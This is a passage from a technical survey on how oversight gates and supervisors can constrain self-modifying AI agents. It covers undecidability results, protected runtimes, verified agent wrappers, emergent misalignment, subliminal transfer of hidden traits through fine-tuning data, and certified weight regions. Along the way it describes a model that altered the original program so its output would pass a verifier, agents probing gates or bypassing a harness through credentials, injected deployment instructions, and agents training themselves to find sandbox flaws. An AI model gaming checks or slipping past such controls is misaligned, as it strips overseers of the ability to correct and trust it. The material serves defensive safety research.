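They conclude that a program could rewrite any safety rule it contains. An internal evaluator may veto such a rewrite, but the evaluator is code in the same program, which could rewrite it too. To preserve a rule unconditionally, the operator has to enforce it from somewhere the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or an external runtime.

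The theorem is about what is possible in principle, which limits what it shows about any particular program. A program whose evaluator rejected every edit would never change, so its internal rules would survive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator restricts which changes a program actually makes. In the earlier example, an internal gate has to recognise and refuse every edit that acts like *k*, and one mistake may remove its power to refuse anything afterwards. An external gate that mistakenly accepts a bad edit can still refuse the next one.

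Some working systems already have a fixed part of this kind. Exo separates the editable harness from a protected layer, which holds the guardian, the record of past events and stored credentials. The agent can add to the record but cannot change or delete earlier entries. An agent that could edit those entries could make a dangerous history look safe to a supervisor whose decisions depend on that history.

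Krentsel and colleagues point out that these protections hold however the agent chooses its edits, but do not guarantee that the agent's behaviour improves. The operator also has to trust the whole protected layer, Exo's core runtime, which has about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 in the harness that the agent starts with.

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its whole method for proving theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, while a fixed runtime checked and scored the results. The agent improved considerably. The runtime ignores the agent's reports of success and checks each proof again against the original theorem. It rejects placeholders for missing steps and commands that could swap in a different theorem. The agent's code runs in separate processes on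 a copy of its workspace, and the runtime reverts or rejects any change it detects to its own files.

This arrangement works well because Lean provides a fixed and exact test of success. The runtime only has to check whether the resulting proofs are correct, not whether an edit to the agent is good. Few safety specifications for general agents have such a test, so a protected gate may still make poor decisions. For example, Exo's default guardian would accept an edit that deleted every safeguard, as long as the new code built.

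The boundary also has to cover more than the agent's own files, because an agent may reach the gate through an administrator's password, a shared server or a person who can change the settings. Each of these routes can have the same effect as *k*.

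## Can a program decide exactly which self-modifications are safe?

The algorithm for a least restrictive supervisor starts from a finite list of states. There is no such list for an agent that rewrites its own code, because the new code can be any program, and its safety depends on what it does when it runs. The gate that judges the new code is also a program. It is sound if it never accepts a modification that lacks the property it should guarantee, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. No gate can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs.

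### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, such as never sending a stored password to an outside address. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide which ones have it, where deciding means always stopping with the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover having at least two safeguards in the prompt file, which a gate can check by reading the file, so it didn't limit the gates in the eight-state example.

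The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves the theorem by showing that any program that decided such a property could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *Recursion Theory; More Advanced Topics* give a shorter proof using Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable procedure *f* that turns programs into programs, Kleene's theorem guarantees a program *n* that behaves exactly like *f*(*n*). A program can therefore obtain its own text and compute with it.

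Suppose that some program could decide a property of behaviour. Choose a program *j* that has the property and a program *k* that lacks it. Let *f* turn every program that has the property into *k*, and every other program into *j*. Some program *n* then behaves exactly like *f*(*n*), so either both have the property or neither does. But by the definition of *f*, exactly one of them has it, which is a contradiction.

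### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* applies this reasoning to gates for self-modification. It concerns improvement, not safety. A program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Replacing the current agent *p* by a candidate *q* is an improvement if *q* has the higher score. The gate V reads both programs, always stops, and accepts or rejects. The proof that V cannot be both sound and complete has five steps:

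1. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. For any program *e*, let *f*(*e*) be the program that runs V on *p* and *e*, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.
3. By Kleene's theorem, some program *q* behaves exactly like *f*(*q*). So *q* runs the gate on itself and then acts against the verdict.
4. If V accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. It is not an improvement, so V is not sound.
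5. If V rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. It is an improvement, so V is not complete.

The proof uses a simple score for convenience, but it also works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another.

The argument also applies to safety, with a small change. It uses a harmful action that an observer could detect in a run, such as sending the password. The program *q* runs the gate on its own code, sends the password if the gate accepts, and stops if it rejects. If the gate accepts *q*, it has accepted an unsafe program, so a sound gate must reject *q*. But then *q* only stops, so the gate has rejected a safe program. This version doesn't involve the current agent, because safety is not a comparison with that agent.

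The paper describes its proof techniques as classical, and its theorem about gates as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem once the current agent is fixed. It adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and results on searching for improvements and recovering guarantees. A Lean formalization covers the gate theorem, the search theorem and the main positive result. Zhang and colleagues, whose programs can rewrite themselves completely, also prove that improvement is undecidable in general.

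### Search, randomness and secrecy

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that it is also impossible to build a searcher that returns one improvement from the agent's proposals whenever there is one, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the proposals. Such a searcher might have been enough for an operator who didn't need a verdict on every candidate. The proof uses a generator whose first proposal is a program *q* and whose other proposals are all the current agent. When *q* runs, it runs the searcher on the generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose *q* and 1 otherwise. So *q* is an improvement exactly when the searcher doesn't choose it.

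In the safety version, every proposal except *q* is openly harmful, and *q* misbehaves if the searcher chooses it but is safe otherwise. Any program the searcher returns is therefore unsafe, and if the searcher returns nothing, it has missed *q*, which was safe.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every candidate. It can use only finitely many coin sequences on a given candidate, so an ordinary program could try them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when this is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate without any coins, which cannot exist. This rules out an error bound that holds for every possible candidate, but not a low average error on the edits that a particular agent proposes.

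Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. A gate with memory fails in the same way, though the candidate that defeats it may depend on what is in memory. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program.

### Every sound gate can be loosened

A finite model has a single least restrictive rule, and an algorithm finds it. For arbitrary programs, no gate can be the least restrictive. This follows from a part of computability theory that *The Self-Improvement Problem* does not use.

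The University of Pennsylvania notes call a set of programs productive if some computable procedure, given any program that lists only members of the set, returns a member missing from that list. The standard example is the set of programs that never stop when run on their own text. The notes also state that if a computable translation sends members of a productive set to members of a second set, and non-members to non-members, then the second set is productive too.

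The consequence for gates follows from those textbook facts. Each program *x* can be translated into a program that runs *x* on its own text in a sealed simulation and sends the password if the simulation ever stops. The translated program is safe exactly when *x* never stops on its own text. The set of programs that never send the password is therefore productive.

For any sound gate, a program can list everything the gate accepts by running the gate on every possible text in turn, and everything on the list is safe. The procedure then returns a safe program that the gate does not accept. One such program runs the gate on its own text and misbehaves only if the gate accepts. The operator can add this program to the gate as an exception. The new gate is still sound and accepts strictly more programs, but it also misses a safe program, which the operator can find in the same way.

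This can go on forever. Automating it does not help, because a program that accepts whatever any gate in the series accepts would also be sound, so it too would fail to accept some safe program.

So no program is the least restrictive sound gate, or even a maximal one. This differs from the case where the oversight layer could not see memory edits, in which there were two maximal supervisors and the operator had to choose between them.

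The set of safe modifications is still well defined. It is the union of the sets that sound gates accept, because for each safe program there is a gate that accepts only that program. A supervisor that permits exactly the safe modifications therefore exists as a mathematical function, but no program computes it.

A program can eventually find every unsafe program by running all programs on all inputs for longer and longer, but no program can eventually confirm every safe one. If one could, running both searches side by side until one gave an answer would make safety decidable. Requiring a proof with each modification doesn't avoid this limit, because a program can list everything that has a proof in a fixed system. A gate that requires proofs therefore misses some safe modifications however long it searches, and this limit is separate from the Löbian obstacle.

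### Rejecting programs without losing behaviour

The safe programs that the gate rejects may not be very useful. The one in the derivation only queries the gate and stops, and no operator would want it. An agent can also often get the same behaviour accepted by writing the program differently.

Suppose a gate accepts only programs that run inside a fixed filter, which blocks any outgoing message containing the password. The gate can check for the filter by reading the program's text, and every program it accepts is safe. A safe program behaves the same inside the filter, apart from running a little slower, because the filter never has anything to block. So although the gate rejects many safe programs because they lack the filter, it doesn't rule out any safe behaviour.

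The filter has to detect the harmful message before it leaves, which may be difficult if the agent can encode the password. The oversight layer must also be able to block the harmful event. If the agent installs code on a server where the layer can't block anything, the gate has to predict what the code will do before accepting it, and Rice's theorem applies again. So the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable events matters even more for arbitrary programs than for finite models.

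In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) built agents in a similar way. A language model writes each agent as a program in a restricted part of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent may call other models, but each call needs a contract, which is a condition on the output that a program can check. A wrapper samples up to five outputs and returns the first that meets the contract. If none does, the wrapper runs a fallback program, which the verifier has already proved will meet the contract. The verifier must then prove that the whole agent satisfies the user's specification on every valid input.

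One of their agents adds annotations to programs to help a verifier prove them correct. Its contract requires the output to be a valid program that leaves the original code unchanged. The fallback returns the original program.

The proof holds for every setting of the model's weights, so training the model cannot break it. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model inside such wrappers on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after. When wrappers enforce a specification this way, the least restrictive rule that still guarantees it allows every change to the wrapped model's weights.

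The constraints didn't make the agents less capable in these experiments. In simulated customer service for a shop, the same small model broke the shop's policies in 76.3% of conversations when it worked alone. An agent written without constraints broke them in 10.3% and resolved 49.4% of the requests. With constraints, the agent broke no policies and resolved 53.6%.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that the system does not check. The user supplies axioms and descriptions of the library functions, and a false one could let a bad agent through. The translation from Dafny to Python also has to be correct. The gate is also incomplete, because the verifier treats anything it can't prove within a time limit as a failure. On one task, finding formulas that fit noisy data and respect known bounds, the system produced a verified program for 33 of 35 problems.

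How much a gate of this type can accept depends on the language the agent must write its edits in. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that accepts a harness edit only if it comes with a recovery procedure that restores the earlier state. Out of 600 tasks, 197 produced useful edits that failed this test. An automated procedure with privileged information could write a working recovery for only 48 of them when the language covered settings, prompts, tools and routing, and for 191 when it also had operations for files, network connections and a few other resources.

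A richer language let the gate accept far more edits under the same test. The test is weaker than a proof because recovery only has to work in 19 of 20 simulated states in each of two groups.

### Infinite models that an algorithm can still handle

Some models with infinitely many states are still much simpler than arbitrary programs. For a safety specification under full observation, an algorithm can make the least restrictive supervisor's decisions in such a model if it can determine which states could lead to an unsafe state through uncontrollable events alone.

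A pushdown system is a finite automaton with a stack of unlimited height, and it can read and change only the top of the stack. It could model an agent with an unlimited undo history, since the agent undoes its latest edit first. An algorithm can construct a finite automaton that recognises exactly the stacks from which such a system can reach an unsafe state, a classical result that goes back to work by Büchi in the 1960s. The gate can then run this automaton on the stack that an edit would produce. This method fails if the specification also needs a stack. Two stacks are enough to simulate any program, so checking controllability becomes undecidable.

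A Petri net has counters, and each event adds fixed amounts to some of them and subtracts fixed amounts from others. No counter may go below zero. One counter could be the number of unreviewed memories, with no upper limit. If the unsafe states are those where certain counters are at or above given values, a backward search from the unsafe states always finishes.

Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can also decide whether a Petri net can reach one exact state, although the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials. An event in a Petri net can require a counter to be at least some number, but it can't require the counter to be zero. If it could, two counters would be enough to simulate any program, and the question would be undecidable. These results concern only safety. Hidden events and the nonblocking requirement can make the problems harder.

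### Tests with a time limit

The main positive result in *The Self-Improvement Problem* covers arbitrary programs but limits how long they run. The operator fixes the number of candidates, the time allowed to generate each one, and the number of steps the gate will run it. A candidate scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within that number of steps. The gate can therefore run every candidate and return the first that scores higher than the current agent. This gate is sound for the bounded score and finds an improvement whenever one exists among the candidates.

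The earlier trick no longer works, because a candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time. The gate has to run candidates for the full number of steps, so it takes longer than any candidate is allowed to take. The limits can vary between agents, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

The result also covers agents that interact with an environment, but only if the sets of actions and observations are finite, the number of steps is fixed, the agent's computation at each step is limited, and the environment is known and has rational probabilities and rewards. The gate then has to examine every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ histories.

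Similarly, a gate can check that a program does no harm within T steps on a finite set of inputs. But the program may still do harm after step T or on another input. The check guarantees safety only if the operator stops the program after T steps and restricts it to the tested inputs.

A bounded score can also mislead the operator over several rounds. The paper constructs a series of agents in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, the series goes as follows:

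| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task. The gate cannot detect the loss because a task that finishes too late scores the same as one that never finishes. None of these agents refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Periodically evaluating the agent with a much longer limit would reveal the problem, but the paper doesn't establish how fast the loss could grow if the agent adapts to the schedule. A safety gate with a time limit has a similar weakness, since a series of accepted edits could add more and more harmful actions that occur just after the limit.

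### Does undecidability matter for real programs?

A sceptic could reply that this matters little in practice. Nobody writes programs that run their own gate and do the opposite, and engineers verify useful programs despite Rice's theorem. Real computers also have finite memory, so the algorithm for finite models applies to them in principle.

The point about finite memory is correct but doesn't help, because one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, too many to check. The rest of the objection is mostly right. *The Self-Improvement Problem* says that its theorems are about the worst case and do not rule out useful gates for restricted settings. Banerjee and colleagues tested four kinds of task, and in three of them they always found a program that passed verification within ten attempts. This suggests operators can often get the behaviour they want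 in a form a verifier can handle.

However, their system was trying to satisfy the verifier and received its error messages as guidance. An agent under pressure to get its edits accepted may instead learn what the gate fails to check by querying it, observing which edits it has accepted before, or reading a reviewer's comments. In the annotation task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone produced programs that verified in 76.8% of cases on one benchmark, but about 3 of those percentage points came from cases where it had changed the original program. A gate that only checked whether the result verified would have accepted these programs. This gap in the check had nothing to do with undecidability, so an operator should probably worry about such gaps first.

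If the agent can propose arbitrary code and the oversight layer can't block harm when it happens, undecidability means that any gate that always returns a decision will either accept some unsafe edits or reject some safe ones. An operator who needs a guarantee has to use a gate that rejects some safe edits, and can then measure how many useful edits it rejects. If it rejects many, giving the agent a better language for its edits or bringing more of its actions under the oversight layer's control will usually help more than trying to improve the gate.

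## Which assumptions fail when the system is a trained neural network?

Gu and Zhu's execution harness is the closest published application of supervisory control to an AI agent. Its supervisor can refuse the agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes. The formal model leaves out the neural network that proposes these actions, and the guarantee holds whatever the network proposes. Guaranteeing anything about changes to the network itself is much harder.

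### From a safe model to a safe system

Gu and Zhu describe the agent's situation with a Petri net, in which some counters track things the agent can use up. For example, each human approval adds one to a counter and each deployment subtracts one, so the agent can never deploy more often than humans have approved, however it words its requests. With a simple "approved" flag, the agent could use the same approval twice. The counters are bounded, so the number of states is finite and the usual algorithm computes the least restrictive nonblocking supervisor.

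The harness carries out a proposed action only if it passes four checks. An interface must translate the proposal into an event of the formal model, a validator must accept its contents, the counters must allow the event, and the supervisor must permit it.

The example of an agent that releases software shows how much the result depends on which events the modeller labels controllable. Suppose a rollout goes live as soon as it finishes. If the modeller assumes that the supervisor can stop a rollout from finishing, the algorithm keeps 28 of the 30 reachable states and the agent can deploy. If the modeller correctly labels that event uncontrollable, the supervisor has to prevent every rollout from starting. An agent that holds an approval can then never use it or complete its task, so a nonblocking supervisor would have to prevent the approval too. If the results of checks and human reviews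 are also uncontrollable, no correct nonblocking supervisor exists.

With a separate publishing step that the supervisor can refuse, the model has 20 counters, 18 kinds of event and 32 reachable states. The algorithm then removes only the two forbidden states, in which a release went live during a freeze.

These results are about the formal model. To extend them to the running system, Gu and Zhu link each actual state, with all its files, credentials and messages, to the formal state that describes it. They prove that if the supervisor keeps the formal model safe and the link meets four conditions, the running system never reaches an unsafe state. In the proof, the two systems start in matching states, every step of the running system leads to matching states again, and an actual state is safe whenever the matching formal state is allowed.

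The theorem needs all four conditions, and Gu and Zhu give an example of what goes wrong without each. The fourth has two parts:

| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The initial states correspond | The formal model starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each real step matches a step of the formal model | The interface records the deletion of the production database as the deletion of a test database |
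| Safety in the formal model implies real safety | The list of forbidden states omits leaked credentials |
| No action bypasses the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line |
| No outside event bypasses the harness | An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the harness, which then admits a release |

Meeting these conditions for a release agent mostly takes careful engineering. The operator can run the agent in a sandbox and let only a trusted program hold the credentials, so the agent can't bypass the harness. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error.

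When a modification changes the network's weights, the fourth condition is still fairly easy to meet, because the operator can make the weight files read-only and run all training through the gate. The second and third conditions are much harder to meet.

### No useful list of states for the weights

Each state in the eight-state example includes the name of the model, S or W. If the agent fine-tunes S (trains it further on new examples), the result is a new model, and the example doesn't determine how many safeguards it needs. To cover such changes, the modeller would have to sort all possible weight settings into finitely many classes and work out which classes each update can lead to. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for a large language model.

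Networks can always be crudely classified as safe or unsafe, but under this classification any update may lead to either class. The supervisor can refuse an update but can't choose its effect, just as Gu and Zhu's supervisor can refuse a tool call but not its result. Since any update may produce an unsafe network, a correct supervisor has to refuse them all, which keeps the guarantee but freezes the weights.

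A separate publishing step would help here too. The agent could train a copy of the network, and the supervisor could permit the training but refuse to replace the running network with an unsafe copy. If the supervisor can't tell safe copies from unsafe ones, it has to refuse every replacement, just as it had to refuse the wider permissions when it could neither see nor block memory edits. So how freely an agent may change its weights depends largely on how well the operator can tell what an update did.

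### The same kind of update can have different effects

A gate can misjudge an update if it predicts the effect from the training data, for example by permitting fine-tuning on code and refusing fine-tuning on criminal advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

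Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The event "fine-tune on insecure code" therefore has at least two possible results, and a few words around the code may determine which one occurs. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, and its cause is still disputed. Even rank-1 adapters, which are very small additions to the weights, can produce it, so limiting the size of updates would not reliably prevent it.

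The effect also varies between models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. A table of effects based on the original result would have been wrong about this model.

Some of the variation is predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the network's internal representation before training. Closer questions tended to draw more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the network's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. These predictions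 could help an operator choose which questions to test first. But the formal model has to include every possible effect, and a correlation doesn't rule any out.

Nadaf prevented the effect in one model by removing a small set of directions from the network's activations throughout training, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. However, the network also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so this was not much better than refusing the update. Three attempts to edit the misalignment out of the trained weights failed. An operator who wants to undo such an update should probably restore a saved copy of the old weights.

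### Training data with no visible trace

A reviewer could find something to object to in the insecure code, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often picks up the teacher's preference. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of answers that named the wolf as favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

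Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It occurred when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. This is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is a common fine-tuning method and a trait that depends on the prompt is easy to miss in tests that use a different one.

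More harmful traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game and fine-tuned students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

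Another teacher in the same study answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, which also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names or no names. An operator who tested that student without using female names would have concluded that the update had changed nothing. Gu and Zhu's first condition can fail in the same way if the network already has a hidden trait when the operator first deploys it.

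A model can pick up another model's preference even when its training data includes none of that model's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student trained only on its own lists and their scores, but its preference still moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and the study established them in only 17 of 48 experimental settings.

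Screening for the trait is also difficult. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing preventive methods require knowing which trait the data might transfer. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because a student can acquire a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports this for colour preferences.

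Traits transfer most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer can also happen between different models if the training questions are broad enough. When an agent fine-tunes itself on its own outputs, teacher and student always come from the same model. If a prompt or memory gives the agent a temporary trait while it writes the training data, the update might make that trait permanent.

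Inspecting the weights may work better than inspecting the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. A gate could use such a method before the agent switches to a new copy. But a correct supervisor would still have to refuse the switch if the method could miss an unsafe trait.

### The specification is about meaning

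Gu and Zhu's guarantee covers which important actions occur, in what order and how often, but not whether their contents are harmless. An approved patch may contain a backdoor, a permitted message may leak data, and a reviewer may be fooled into approving something malicious. The formal model can count memory writes but does not include the text written.

The gap is wider for changes to weights, because often the whole concern is what the network will say or do. "The network never becomes misaligned" can't serve as a specification until someone defines a test for misalignment. Nadaf, following Betley and colleagues, has another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially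 when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

A supervisor can block every switch to a copy that fails the test and allow everything else. Whether this makes the agent safe depends on Gu and Zhu's third condition, which the theory does not help establish. A better algorithm for computing the supervisor would not make the test more accurate.

### Learning the formal model from data

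An operator without a formal model could try to learn one from records of what the agent and its environment have done. In *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026) instead build a supervisor directly from such records. The operator has a finite set of observed sequences and a finite set of sequences known to be impossible. Many plants may fit these data, and the supervisor must be correct for all of them.

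Leaving aside the requirement that work can finish, let K be the set of observed sequences that meet the specification, together with their prefixes. A supervisor can achieve K in every plant that fits the data if and only if, after every sequence in K, each uncontrollable event either leads to another sequence in K or is known to be impossible at that point. This is the ordinary controllability condition, except that the operator must assume an uncontrollable event can happen unless they know it cannot.

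Suppose the operator of the eight-state agent has seen only *dw* and *wd*, and knows that the provider can't replace the model twice. The condition holds, so there is a correct supervisor that permits exactly ε, *d*, *w*, *dw* and *wd*. But if the records also contain *da* but not *daw*, the condition fails, because nobody has observed what happens if the provider replaces the model after the repair. The supervisor then has to refuse the repair until the operator has more data. When the data are insufficient for the whole specification, Liu and colleagues compute the largest part for which they are sufficient. The resulting supervisor is still safe, but it is maximally permissive only relative to the data and may be much stricter than one computed from the true plant.

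Events that can always happen again, such as messages from users, create a more basic limit. If K contains ε, it must also contain a sequence of one message, a sequence of two, and so on without end, but finite data contain only finitely many sequences. No finite set of records is therefore enough unless the operator adds an assumption about the plant, for example that a message leaves the state unchanged.

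For weight updates, the uncontrollable event that matters is the network becoming unsafe after the agent submits an update. The specification excludes this event, so the operator has to know that it is impossible. A thousand updates that turned out well may be good evidence that bad updates are rare, but they don't show that bad updates are impossible, so they support only a probabilistic guarantee.

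### Certified regions of weights

The operator can also put limits on the weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to look for a connected region around the current weights in which every setting meets the specification. If the agent proposes an update that would leave the region, the gate moves the weights to the nearest point inside it. The method doesn't depend on the training data or algorithm, so data with hidden traits cannot break the certified property. The agent can also make any number of updates, because the weights never leave the region.

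More precisely, let φ(θ, *x*, *y*) score how badly the network with weights θ does on an input *x* with correct output *y*. A region T is acceptable if it contains the current weights and

E[φ(θ, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ in T,

where E is the average over the task and δ is the worst average score that the operator accepts.

As with controllable languages, the union of any collection of acceptable regions is also acceptable. The union is connected because all the regions contain the current weights, and every weight setting in it meets the specification. So there is a single largest acceptable region, which would be the least restrictive constraint of this kind, but computing it is intractable.

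Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use simpler shapes, mainly boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. They pass these limits through the network layer by layer to bound the worst score anywhere in the box. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. The bound may be higher than the true worst score but never lower, so the method never certifies a box whose worst average score on the test examples is too high.

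There is generally no single least restrictive safe box, because the union of two boxes is usually not a box. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at zero and never negative, and is safe as long as their sum is at most 1. The largest safe region is a triangle. One safe box lets the first weight rise to 0.8 and the second to 0.2, and another does the reverse. Neither can grow without becoming unsafe, so no safe box contains both. The largest safe box lets each weight rise to 0.5 and covers half of the triangle. With ten weights and the same rule, the largest safe box covers less than 0.04% of the safe region.

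Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the bounds also become looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In one of their image experiments, they updated only the final layer after the first task. In another example, the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early in the search, before it had finished enlarging them, so the largest boxes were not the most useful.

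The guarantee also covers only average performance on a known task, and it has a small probability of being wrong because that average is estimated from a finite sample. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a similar box for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and requires the agent to act safely in every state in a chosen set. This is closer to guaranteeing that "something bad never happens", but only for the chosen states. Emergent misalignment appears on questions unrelated to the training task, so a region certified for the task alone would not exclude it.

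### Allowing for wrong transitions

An operator could instead keep a simple formal model and use Shih and colleagues' method to check which errors in the model the supervisor tolerates. If the specification only requires avoiding certain states, there is a single largest set of tolerated errors.

In the eight-state example, an update to S could go wrong without anybody noticing. If the damaged model needs two safeguards, the least restrictive supervisor still keeps the agent safe, because it never lets the number of safeguards fall below two. If the damaged model needs three, the agent may be unsafe at (2,S), and the supervisor would have to refuse every deletion to prevent this. If the damaged model needs four, no supervisor can guarantee safety.

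The system remains safe if the actual errors are among those the method tolerates, but each extra margin for error makes the constraints less permissive. The method is useful when something else limits the damage an update can do. For a language model, the operator usually doesn't know that limit.

### Leaving the network outside the formal model

Gu and Zhu guarantee only properties of the discrete events around the network. Their proof covers every possible series of proposals, and therefore every setting of the weights, including one that fine-tuning has made malicious. For such a specification, the least restrictive gate can accept every weight update, as it could with the verified wrappers of Banerjee and colleagues. Safety and maximal permissiveness both still hold, although in this setting the least restrictive supervisor may refuse more of the agent's proposals than a stricter one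 would.

Gu and Zhu simulated an agent that follows injected instructions to deploy immediately, using a script in place of a language model. They ran 10,000 episodes at each injection rate, up to 50%. With the harness, no unauthorised deployment occurred, which follows from its design because the agent can't deploy without an approval. With a classifier that blocked most injected requests, unauthorised deployments occurred in about 15% of episodes even without injections, because the script sometimes asked to deploy too early by mistake. The simulation doesn't show how often a real model would follow such instructions, or whether it would stop trying after a refusal.

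The guarantee still depends on the weights in one respect. A sandbox that contains one network may not contain another that is better at finding security flaws. If the agent can train itself to find these flaws, accepting every weight update could eventually let it bypass the harness, which would violate a condition of the guarantee. The operator should then either test the sandbox against each new version or refuse updates that improve this ability.

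This approach also limits what the specification can require. In the eight-state example, "avoid unsafe states" depends on how many safeguards the network needs, which is a fact about its behaviour. The operator can instead require that at least two safeguards are always present. This depends only on recorded events, so a supervisor can enforce it exactly, whatever happens to the weights. But the operator has to test the network to support the claim that two safeguards are enough, and each weight update may make that claim false.

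## What can gates that rely on statistical evidence guarantee?

Tests cover only a sample of each new network's behaviour, so a gate that accepts or rejects updates based on test results will sometimes be wrong. Its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts an unsafe update, and its true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a safe one.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how these rates can behave if the agent proposes updates for ever. Write δₙ for the false acceptance rate at the *n*th update and *t*ₙ for the true acceptance rate. Scrivens requires both

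Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ *t*ₙ = ∞.

If the first sum is finite, then with probability 1 the gate accepts only finitely many unsafe updates, even if every proposed update is unsafe. This is weaker than guaranteeing a safety specification, which a single unsafe update can violate. A sum of at most 0.05 would be more useful because it limits the probability of ever accepting an unsafe update to 5%. If the second sum is also finite, the gate accepts a finite expected number of safe updates, so the agent eventually stops changing.

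A gate can meet the first condition by rejecting every update, or the second by accepting every update. It fails the first if its false acceptance rate is the same positive number at every update.

### Why the two rates fall together

The gate sees certain features of each update, such as test scores. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that wherever a safe update's features can fall, an unsafe update's can fall too. Let ℓ(*x*) be how many times likelier the features *x* are for a safe update than for an unsafe one, and let P⁻ be the distribution of features among unsafe updates. If the gate accepts the region A, its two rates are

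δ = ∫_A dP⁻ and *t* = ∫_A ℓ dP⁻.

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then gives for any α > 1

*t* ≤ *C*δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α and *C* = (∫ ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α).

The integral in *C* runs over all possible features, so *C* doesn't depend on the gate. With α = 2, the true acceptance rate is at most *C* times the square root of the false acceptance rate. Suppose the gate uses a single score that is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe updates, with means one standard deviation apart. Then *C* is about 1.65, and at a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the true acceptance rate is at most 0.17%.

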